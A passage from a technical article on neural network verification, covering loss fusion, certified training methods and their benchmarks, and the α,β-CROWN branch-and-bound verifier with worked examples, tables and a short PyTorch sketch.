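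In the 2020 auto_LiRPA paper, Xu's group removed the dependence on $K$ with loss fusion, which adds the loss to the computational graph and bounds it directly. Training needs only an upper bound on the loss, so the individual score differences don't need separate backward passes.

Write the loss as $\log S$, with $S = 1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}$. The logarithm never decreases, so an upper bound on $S$ is enough. The program finds it as follows:

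1. IBP gives an interval for each $-m_i$.
2. On that interval, the exponential lies below the chord through its two endpoints. If the chord has slope $s_i$ and intercept $c_i$, then $e^{-m_i} \le -s_i m_i + c_i$.
3. Adding the chords gives $S \le 1 + \sum_i c_i - \sum_i s_i m_i$. The right-hand side is one linear function of the scores, so the backward pass starts with a single row.
4. The pass carries this row back to the input as usual, and the program takes the logarithm of the resulting bound.

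The backward pass now carries one row per image regardless of the number of classes, so it takes time proportional to $r$, the same order as IBP.

Fusing the loss can also tighten the bound. Suppose there are two wrong classes with $-m_1 = x$ and $-m_2 = -x$, where $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. Bounding the two differences separately sets both to their worst value, 1, so $S \le 1 + 2e \approx 6.44$. The chord of the exponential on $[-1, 1]$ has slope 1.175 and intercept 1.543. Adding the two chords cancels the $x$ terms and gives $S \le 1 + 2 \times 1.543 \approx 4.09$, which is the true maximum.

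Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the older method's if both start from the same intervals for the score differences. In practice the intervals may differ, because loss fusion has to take them from IBP to limit computation, while the older method runs a backward pass for each difference. If IBP gave $[-2, 2]$ for both terms in the example, the fused bound would be 8.52, worse than the 6.44 from separate passes. This may be why Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, got generally better results on CIFAR-10 with loss fusion turned off.

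### The results of 2020

Xu's group trained four image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet with ε = 1/255 and measured the timings on four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. The table compares pure IBP with IBP plus a fused backward pass. "Verified" is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly over the whole region.

| Network | IBP: correct | IBP: verified | Fused: correct | Fused: verified | Seconds per epoch: ordinary / IBP / fused |
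|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 21.5% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 12.7% | 57 / 112 / 163 |
| DenseNet | 21.6% | 13.1% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 135 / 319 / 514 |
| WideResNet | 26.5% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 133 / 408 / 636 |
| ResNeXt | 21.1% | 12.3% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 93 / 191 / 338 |

Training with loss fusion took 3 to 5 times as long as ordinary training and about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as IBP training. Without loss fusion, all four networks ran out of memory. Even with it, WideResNet used 39 GB across the four cards.

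Xu's group claims a gain in efficiency of two orders of magnitude. That roughly matches the drop from 199 rows to one, but the measured speedups are much smaller because the group could time training both with and without loss fusion only on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, loss fusion cut the time per epoch from 56 to 33 seconds for CNN-7 and from 133 to 56 seconds for ResNeXt, and it reduced memory use by about half. Its main benefit was making it possible to train on hundreds of classes.

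On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes, a WideResNet classified 16.2% correctly and 8.7% with a proof. Gowal's group had earlier reached 16.0% and 6.1% with IBP. These were the first networks trained on linear relaxations at this scale, but they were far too inaccurate for practical use.

Certified training also helped with the LSTM film-review classifier, for which linear bounds had given no guarantees. After training against changes to up to six words, the classifier had a verified accuracy of 76.6%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.4%. Pure IBP training gave a verified accuracy of 76.2%, so the tighter bound contributed little for this model.

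### The paradox of certified training

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training on tighter bounds usually produces networks that are harder to verify, even though tighter bounds prove more about a given network. The researchers trained the same small networks with each of five relaxations and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified images against ε.

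| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, FashionMNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 40.4% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| IBP with a final backward pass | 2.15 | 75.4% | 41.1% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 35.0% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 30.2% | out of memory |

The FashionMNIST column is for a fully connected network and the others are for convolutional ones. IBP is the loosest relaxation, but it came first on all the convolutional networks and was 0.7 points behind the best result on the fully connected one.

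The result for hBox shows that the problem is in the optimisation. hBox treats unstable neurons as IBP does but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones, so it is provably tighter than IBP on every network. The best weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many images as the best weights for IBP, but gradient descent failed to find them when training with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $w$ a trainable number. For $w$ between −1 and 0, CROWN's rule gives the lower line a slope of 0, which yields the exact lower bound of 1. Once $w$ exceeds 0, the slope switches to 1 and the bound drops to $w$, just above 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The example network in the first section lies exactly on such a jump, between lower bounds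 of −2 and 0. A gradient describes only the slope on one side of a jump, so a training step can cross to the side with the looser bound without the gradient reflecting the change.

The other reason is what they call sensitivity. IBP bounds are piecewise linear in the first-layer weights. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line has slope $u/(u-l)$, so the weights appear in both numerator and denominator, and each further layer multiplies such fractions together. With $M$ neurons per layer and $B$ further blocks of a ReLU and an affine layer, the degree of the resulting fraction can reach

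$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}.$$

For $M = 100$ and $B = 2$ that is 18 million, though this is a worst-case limit that a real network may not reach. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

A comparison of five relaxations can't separate these effects because the relaxations differ in several ways. Jovanović's group isolated the jumps better in a further experiment that widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU. One version always added 1.5 at each end, while others added an amount that rose from 0 to 1.5 and then dropped back in a sawtooth. The sawtooth versions were always tighter. With about one jump per unit, the network reached 79.6% certified accuracy on MNIST, against 77.3% for the constant version. With 1,000 jumps per unit, it fell to 11.3%, the level of a network that has learned nothing.

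The group also tried to improve the tighter relaxations. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removed the switching but introduced a new jump where neurons become inactive. Removing that jump as well made the bounds much looser. Both versions did worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications the group tried beat IBP.

The results of Xu's group seem to contradict this, since a backward pass improved on IBP for every image classifier they trained. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that combining relaxations can avoid the paradox. Their table covers networks of three to five layers, each trained with a single relaxation throughout.

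### Short warm-up and mixed losses

CROWN-IBP already offered one way around the problem. It trains on a weighted average of two lower bounds on the score differences,

$$(1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{backward}},$$

with β falling from 1 to 0. An average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. Training therefore starts with the tighter bound, when IBP is at its loosest, and finishes with IBP alone.

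Early IBP training also needed a long warm-up, during which ε rises from 0 to its target. Gowal's group spent hundreds of epochs on this and moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the verified one. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the warm-up with batch normalisation, specialised starting weights and an extra penalty term. According to De Palma and colleagues, these changes cut training time considerably and removed both the shift between losses and the shift from backward bounds to IBP.

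A later line of work dropped the requirement that the training loss be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR, from 2023, first attacks the image and then runs IBP on a small box around the input that the attack found. The box covers only part of the full region, so the loss can miss the true worst case. Certification remains sound because a separate verifier produces any proof after training.

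De Palma's group showed that an even simpler recipe works. Their MTL-IBP loss is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{verified}},$$

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the ReLU slopes. In the earlier example, if the attack lowers the score differences to 0.5 and 1.5, the attack loss is 0.60. With α = 0.1 and a verified loss of 1.46, the mixed loss is 0.69.

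At α = 0 this is adversarial training, which gives accurate networks that are hard to verify, and at α = 1 it is IBP training, which gives networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. SABR can move between the same two extremes by changing the size of its box. De Palma and colleagues argue that this adjustability is what matters, because several simple mixtures reached state-of-the-art results. They also found that the setting whose loss is closest to the true worst case isn't necessarily the best for training.

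Their attack was usually a single gradient step. Their bound was plain IBP, so MTL-IBP has no coefficient matrix and does not need loss fusion. Loss fusion had solved an engineering problem, but later progress in certified training came mainly from changing the loss.

### Retuning the methods with CTRAIN

By the mid-2020s it was hard to tell how large that advance was, because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers reported one hand-picked combination. Two libraries, CTRAIN and *CTBENCH* (2024), now let the methods be compared under common conditions. *CTBENCH* gives all certified methods the same starting weights and training phases. It also computes batch-normalisation statistics over the full batch even when a GPU has to process the batch in pieces, so users with less memory can train under the same conditions.

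Kaulen's group used CTRAIN to compare IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. An automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each task, scoring them with bounds that take little compute. The group then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks and kept every combination that no other beat on both kinds of accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, SABR had the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy, by a small margin. The older methods also did much better than their published results, with CROWN-IBP gaining nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over the best earlier figures. With ε = 8/255, all four methods gave similar results, and IBP, from 2018, was still among the best choices when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

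They also found that the gradual shift from the ordinary to the verified loss was important for IBP and CROWN-IBP. The short warm-up recipe had dropped this shift, so newer methods appeared further ahead partly because the older ones were trained with weak settings.

The absolute numbers in this field are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, and Kaulen's group did the same for comparability. When the group used separate validation images instead, every method did worse on the test set.

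### Training with batched zonotopes in CORA

The team behind CORA, a MATLAB verifier from Munich, took a different approach and trained on the size of the output set. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, push a zonotope through the network for each training image. If the output zonotope $\mathcal{Y}$ has centre $c$ and a generator matrix $G$ with $n$ rows, their loss is

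$$(1 - \tau)\,L(c) + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\,\|\mathcal{Y}\|_F, \qquad \|\mathcal{Y}\|_F = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}.$$

The first term rewards accuracy at the centre and the second penalises large output sets. The setting τ balances them.

In the example network, the output zonotope is $y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2$, with nonzero generators of 1, ½ and ½. Its size by this formula is $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. The derivative with respect to each generator is proportional to that generator, so the derivatives here are 0.82, 0.41 and 0.41, and training shrinks the longest generators fastest. Koller's group calls the result a gradient set, because each point of the output set has its own gradient, pointing towards the centre, whereas IBP training uses one gradient, taken at the worst corner of the output box.

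All of this runs on a GPU in batches. At an affine layer, one matrix product handles the centres and generators of every image. At a nonlinear layer, the program encloses each neuron's activation function around the line joining the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. It finds the largest error of this line by checking a few known points, which for ReLU are $l$, $u$ and 0. Earlier versions of CORA's enclosure fitted polynomials to samples, which was too slow to repeat at every training step.

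The number of generators limits the size of the networks, because each nonlinear layer adds one generator per neuron. An MNIST image starts with 784 generators and has about 2,500 after seven layers of 250 neurons. Storing them takes 2.5 MB for one layer of one image, while IBP needs 2 KB. For the convolutional layer with 65,536 neurons, the new generators alone would take 17.2 GB, the same as the dense coefficient matrix in the previous section.

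Koller and colleagues report results competitive with other robust training methods, using networks that fast verifiers can check without splitting. Their zonotopes still contain the slope $u/(u-l)$, so the sensitivity that Jovanović's group blamed for DeepZ's poor results remains. The new loss may make this sensitivity less harmful, but testing that would require varying the loss and the relaxation separately.

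CORA can also reuse the batched code during verification to process many split input sets together, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the idea to barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. There, the program trains and verifies the network at the same time.

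### Six networks that are slow to verify

A network trained on a mixed loss with a small α is more accurate, but simple bounds prove less about it, so a complete verifier has to search for the remaining proofs. Kaulen measured this extra work for the 2026 competition with the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark's six networks, all trained on the MTL-IBP loss with CTRAIN. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

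The last column below is the correctly classified images minus the certified and undecided ones. If no misclassified image timed out, these are the images for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample.

| Task | Network | Correct | Certified | Undecided | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
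| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The certified share on Tiny ImageNet is far higher than the 15.9% in 2020, although some of the gain comes from the stronger verifier. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided. It spent 1,000 seconds on each of these, about 830 hours in total.

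The benchmark contains ten properties per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. Kaulen, who proposed it, argued that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training. The table supports this for CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, where the wide network has the lower certified accuracy. If every undecided property were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and overtake the narrower one at 72.6%, so the verifier's time limit may determine which network looks better.

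At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy is limited mainly by the networks. Over 20% of the images are correctly classified but apparently have counterexamples, so certifying them would require better networks. A perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 points of certified accuracy.

Longer searches also matter less for comparing training methods than for verifying a particular network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and found the same set of best trade-offs. For ε = 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than raising time limits further. For existing networks, however, settling the undecided properties depends on a faster search.

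## α,β-CROWN: bound propagation inside a batched search

When a bound is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem and bound the pieces separately. Each piece covers fewer cases, so its bound is usually tighter. This technique, branch and bound, comes from combinatorial optimisation. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on auto_LiRPA, applies it to large batches of pieces on a GPU. It is named after two refinements of CROWN: α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower bounding lines, and β-CROWN, which includes the constraints from each split when computing bounds.

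### One round of the search

The program keeps a list of undecided subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It can split a subproblem by halving the range of one input, or by taking an unstable neuron and treating its positive and negative cases separately. Each round has five steps:

1. The program takes a batch of subproblems from the list.
2. It bounds all of them together, with one batch axis in every array.
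3. It discards each subproblem whose bound proves the property.
4. For each of the others, it chooses a neuron or an input coordinate to split.
5. It adds the two halves of each split to the list.

The search proves the property when no pieces remain on the list. The program also runs attacks, and if one finds a counterexample, the search ends because the property is false. If time runs out, the worst bound among the remaining pieces is still valid for the whole region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al., 2021) uses this bound to stop the search early and treat it as an incomplete verifier.

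The first section's network shows how splitting helps. Its output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, with $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. A single backward pass gives $y \le 3$, so it cannot prove the true property $y \le 2.5$. The search proves it in three rounds:

| Round | Subproblem | Upper bound on $y$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no sign fixed | 3 | split on $z_1$ |
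| 2 | $z_1 \le 0$ | 2 | proven |
| 2 | $z_1 \ge 0$ | 3 | split on $z_2$ |
| 3 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | 2 | proven |
| 3 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | 2 | proven |

Fixing a sign makes that neuron's relaxation exact, but it does not always tighten the bound immediately. With $z_1 \ge 0$, the bound is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which still reaches 3.

The whole search fits in a few tensor operations:

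```python
import torch

W = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
signs = torch.zeros(1, 2)              # 0 = free, 1 = positive, -1 = negative
while len(signs):
    slope = (signs + 1) / 2            # 1/2 for a free neuron, else 1 or 0
    const = (signs == 0).sum(dim=1)    # a free neuron's upper line adds 1
    upper = (slope @ W).abs().sum(dim=1) + const
    signs = signs[upper > 2.5]         # discard what is proven
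    i = (signs == 0).float().argmax(dim=1)
    rows = torch.arange(len(signs))
    pos, neg = signs.clone(), signs.clone()
    pos[rows, i], neg[rows, i] = 1, -1
    signs = torch.cat([pos, neg])
```

Each row of `signs` is a subproblem, and the code processes all the rows together without looping over them, so it would handle a thousand unchanged. It would run forever on a false property, because it has no attack to search for counterexamples and no time limit.

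The code always splits the first free neuron. A real verifier chooses more carefully, because a poor choice can double the number of subproblems without tightening any bound. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. One part of its score is the intercept of the neuron's upper line, $-ul/(u-l)$, times the size of the coefficient on that line. This product is the slack that the line's constant adds to the bound. Both neurons in the example score 1, so the two choices are equally good.

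The search also starts with too few subproblems to keep a GPU busy. Splitting each subproblem on one neuron per round takes ten rounds to turn one subproblem into 1,024. *Fast and Complete* therefore splits on several neurons at once, which fills the batch sooner.

Halving input ranges works well when a network has few inputs, such as the five of an ACAS Xu network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one changes very little, so the program splits on neurons instead.

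### Tuning the slopes

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed, and choosing better slopes for the lower lines is often the way to tighten a bound with the least computation. For example, the skip-connection network from the auto_LiRPA section has output $v = y - x_1$. If both neurons use the same slope $a$, the backward pass gives $v \ge (2a - 1)\,x_1$, so the lower bound is $-|2a - 1|$. This is −1 at CROWN's usual slopes of 0 and 1, and 0 at $a = ½$, which is exact.

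PyTorch finds the best slope by differentiating the bound with respect to $a$. At $a = 0$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is −1. The bound increases by 1 per unit increase in the coefficient, and the coefficient increases by 2 per unit increase in $a$, so the derivative is 2. With a step size of 0.05, one gradient step moves $a$ to 0.1 and the bound to −0.8. Four more steps take $a$ to 0.5 and the bound to 0.

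In a larger network the steps usually overshoot, so the program can reduce the step size as it goes and keep the best bound found so far. It also resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the program can stop after any number of steps. A typical run takes 10 or 20 steps, each of which computes the bound and its gradient, so a tuned bound takes many times more computation than an untuned one.

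With the best slopes, the bound matches that of a linear program (LP) that uses the same intermediate bounds. The match holds because the slopes correspond to the LP's dual variables, which measure how much each constraint contributes to the solution. α,β-CROWN can get a tighter bound than that LP by also tuning the intermediate bounds, which the LP takes as fixed.

### Split constraints as multipliers

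The code above uses a neuron's fixed sign only to choose the correct line for it. It then takes the worst case over the whole box, including points where the neuron has the other sign. For some properties, this prevents the search from ever finishing.

Suppose the program has to prove $v \ge -0.5$ and keeps every free slope at 0. The first bound is −1. After the program fixes both neurons as positive, $v$ equals $x_1$, whose minimum over the box is still −1. The other three sign combinations give $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $-x_1$, which also have a minimum of −1. No neurons remain to split, and the program still has not proven the target bound. The bound for the positive case comes from $x_1 = -1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot both be positive.

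β-CROWN corrects this by adding the constraints to the backward pass. If a subproblem requires $z_j \ge 0$, then $-\beta_j z_j$ is never positive there for any $\beta_j \ge 0$. Adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid. In the backward pass, this means subtracting $\beta_j$ from the coefficient of $z_j$, or adding it if the subproblem requires $z_j \le 0$. For the case with both neurons positive,

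$$v \;\ge\; x_1 - \beta_1 z_1 - \beta_2 z_2 \;=\; (1 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)\,x_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,x_2.$$

With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere. The same values work for the other three cases, so the property holds. The program uses gradient steps to tune the multipliers, which have no upper limit, together with the slopes. Each split neuron adds only one number to the arrays and doesn't require an LP solver.

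Multipliers also reveal contradictory splits. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a small network whose two hidden inputs are

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7,$$

with $x_1$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-2, 1]$. Each can have either sign, but no input gives $z_1 \le 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ together. With multipliers of $5t$ and $t$, the added term is

$$5t\,z_1 - t\,z_2 \;=\; t\,(37 - 34x_2) \;\ge\; 3t.$$

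Raising $t$ increases the lower bound without limit, so the bound soon passes any threshold and the program discards the subproblem. This is correct because an empty set of inputs contains no counterexample.

Xu and Zhang's group did not yet have these multipliers in 2020. They showed that a search that splits on neurons is incomplete if it uses only bound propagation, because it can't detect contradictions, and they called an LP solver when needed.

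### The gains over solver-based search

α-CROWN's developers reported a speedup of around 30 times over a basic search that solves an LP for each subproblem. Against the best complete verifiers of the time, the gain was up to 3 times. The larger figure combines several changes, including a GPU in place of a CPU, tuned slopes, and batches of subproblems. The smaller one is a better measure of the progress over other well-engineered tools.

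β-CROWN's developers later reported cutting the time of LP-based searches by up to three orders of magnitude on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. They also compared it with verifiers based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that usually gives the tightest bounds but takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues obtained higher verified accuracy in about a thousandth of the time. A verifier can therefore gain more from many cheap, loose bounds on small pieces than from one expensive, tight bound on the whole region.

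Neither comparison shows how much an LP solver slows down an otherwise identical search. Clip-and-Verify tested this more directly on one hard ACAS Xu property, running the same search with its own GPU routine and with Gurobi, each tightening the same bounds under linear constraints. The GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round. Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, and was only slightly more accurate.

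They also tried PDLP, the LP solver from the first section that takes gradient-like steps. Limited to ten iterations, it took 4.21 seconds and failed to return a valid bound in 48% of cases. PDLP suits a single very large LP, but the search involves millions of small ones.

### Cutting planes, learned conflicts and smooth functions

The multiplier method works for any linear constraint that holds in a subproblem, not only fixed signs. GCP-CROWN uses it for cutting planes that link several neurons, like MN-BaB's joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. GCP-CROWN's constraints can involve a neuron's input, its output and a variable $r$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, the cuts came from CPLEX, another commercial solver.

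BICCOS, by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), derives cuts from the search itself. When the program discards a subproblem, it has shown that no counterexample has that combination of signs. In the network with contradictory splits, $z_1$ cannot be negative while $z_2$ is positive, which gives the cut $r_2 \le r_1$. Every other subproblem can then use the cut, even if neither neuron's sign is fixed yet. BICCOS can generate hundreds of useful cuts during a search, and it works on networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

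NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also reuses failed combinations but organises its search like a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. It takes its bounds from auto_LiRPA. Each neuron has a logical variable that is true if the neuron is active. When the bounds rule out a combination of signs, NeuralSAT records a clause that forbids it. In the example, the clause is "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive". When a later branch makes neuron 1 inactive, NeuralSAT infers from the clause that neuron 2 is inactive, without computing a bound. Without the clause, the same contradiction could appear in up to 1,024 branches if the search had already split ten other neurons.

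GenBaB extends the search beyond ReLU. It splits the input of a smooth function at a chosen point and relaxes each part separately. For $x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, the chord lies up to 1 above the curve. After a split at 0, each half has its own chord, at most ¼ above the curve. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* applies this method to networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU activations, and to the products inside LSTMs and Transformers. It also covers AC optimal power flow, a problem from electricity networks that involves more than a neural network.

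Splitting a ReLU once makes its bounds exact, but the bounds on a smooth function never become exact. More splits can keep shrinking the error, so the program can prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never settle one that only just holds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* therefore describes β-CROWN as complete only for networks whose nonlinear functions are all piecewise linear.

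### Clip-and-Verify

During the search, α,β-CROWN normally keeps the intermediate bounds it computed at the start, because recomputing them for every subproblem would take too long. But as splits accumulate, these bounds become much looser than necessary. Clip-and-Verify tightens them using linear bounds that the program has already computed, which avoids repeating the backward passes.

When the program splits on a neuron, that neuron's linear bounds turn the condition $z_j \le 0$ into a linear constraint on the network's inputs. When the program splits on inputs instead, the constraint comes from the final bound on $f$. If the backward pass gives $f \ge a^\top x + c$ and the property is $f \ge 0$, then every input with $a^\top x + c \ge 0$ is already safe, and only inputs with $a^\top x + c \le 0$ need more work.

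Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. In the network with contradictory splits, the constraint $z_1 \le 0$ means $x_1 \le 7x_2 - 6$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ is at most 1, and since $x_1$ is at least −1, $x_2$ is at least 5/7. The box shrinks from $[-1, 2] \times [-2, 1]$ to $[-1, 1] \times [\tfrac57, 1]$. The program then evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds on the new box. In one network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for new backward passes.

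Complete clipping tightens the bound of each chosen neuron directly. To bound $z_2$ from above under the constraint $z_1 \le 0$, the program introduces a multiplier $\beta$ and finds the value of $\beta$ that minimises the maximum of $z_2 - \beta z_1$ over the original box. This maximum is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with corners at 1/7 and 5, where a coefficient changes sign. It falls from 5 at $\beta = 0$ to −3 at $\beta = 5$ and then rises, so $z_2$ is at most −3. The program finds the lowest corner by sorting, without gradient steps, and can do this for many neurons and subproblems at once. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the tightest one.

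The network's output is $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, and the property is $f \ge 0$. With lower slopes of 1 and no clipping, CROWN's lower bound on $f$ is −19/6. In the half where $z_1 \le 0$, relaxed clipping raises the bound to −2. Complete clipping shows that both neurons are inactive in that half, so $f = 0$ and the property holds there. The property is false in the other half, where the input $(2, 1)$ gives $f = -1$, so an attack that found this input would disprove the property for the whole problem.

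A box can be a poor approximation of the remaining inputs. In the first section's network, the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ removes half of the square $[-1, 1]^2$, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the whole square. Splitting the square first helps, because on the half where $x_1 \ge 0$, the constraint gives $x_2 \le 0$, which cuts that half's box in two. Zhou and Chavez's group therefore clips after each split, a change they call reordering.

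They tested all this on three competition benchmarks where the search splits on inputs. These are lsnc, which checks controllers, ACAS Xu, and nn4sys, which contains networks for computer systems. The times cover the verified properties only:

| Benchmark | Clipping | Verified | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 40 | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | relaxed, reordered | 40 | 66.4 million | 98 s |
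| lsnc | complete | 40 | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | none | 138 | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed, reordered | 139 | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 139 | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | none | 194 | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | relaxed, reordered | 194 | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| nn4sys | complete | 194 | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Clipping reduces time much less than it reduces the number of subproblems. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took nearly 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping.

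The ACAS Xu times probably overstate the gain. In the paper's breakdown by property, the unclipped search takes about 1 second on each easy property and 19 seconds on a hard one, which adds up to roughly 160 seconds rather than 281. Most of the real benefit came from two hard properties. Complete clipping cut the time on one from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds and finished the other, on which the unclipped search timed out, in 6.9 seconds.

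The benefit of clipping is clearest on much harder problems. One task, with a three-day limit, was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of states. The search without clipping timed out. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a larger version of the task, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. The verifier is increasingly used for control, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a tutorial.

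On image classifiers, the search splits on neurons. Zhou and Chavez's group ran these versions on the same hardware, so the results also show what the cutting planes contribute. Times and subproblem counts are averages per verified property:

| Benchmark | Method | Verified | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | β-CROWN | 20 | 30,950 | 29.4 s |
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | GCP-CROWN | 25 | 16,615 | 63.5 s |
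| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | BICCOS | 25 | 12,730 | 31.7 s |
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 20,191 | 28.2 s |
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 14,033 | 46.5 s |
| CIFAR-100 | β-CROWN | 119 | 1,536 | 8.2 s |
| CIFAR-100 | BICCOS | 121 | 770 | 8.8 s |
| CIFAR-100 | β-CROWN with clipping | 126 | 153 | 6.6 s |
| CIFAR-100 | BICCOS with clipping | 131 | 122 | 8.2 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | β-CROWN | 135 | 831 | 8.7 s |
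| Tiny ImageNet | BICCOS | 138 | 498 | 9.7 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | β-CROWN with clipping | 140 | 188 | 9.5 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | BICCOS with clipping | 144 | 118 | 10.5 s |

Cuts helped most on the small oval22 networks, where they raised the number of verified properties from 20 to 25. Clipping helped more on the larger networks. One reason is that the program clips for all score differences in one batch but generates cuts for each difference separately, and Tiny ImageNet has 199 differences. The average times also understate the gain, because a method that proves harder properties includes their longer times in its average.

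Even with the best version, 37 CIFAR-100 properties remained between the 131 verified and the upper limit of 168 that the paper gives.

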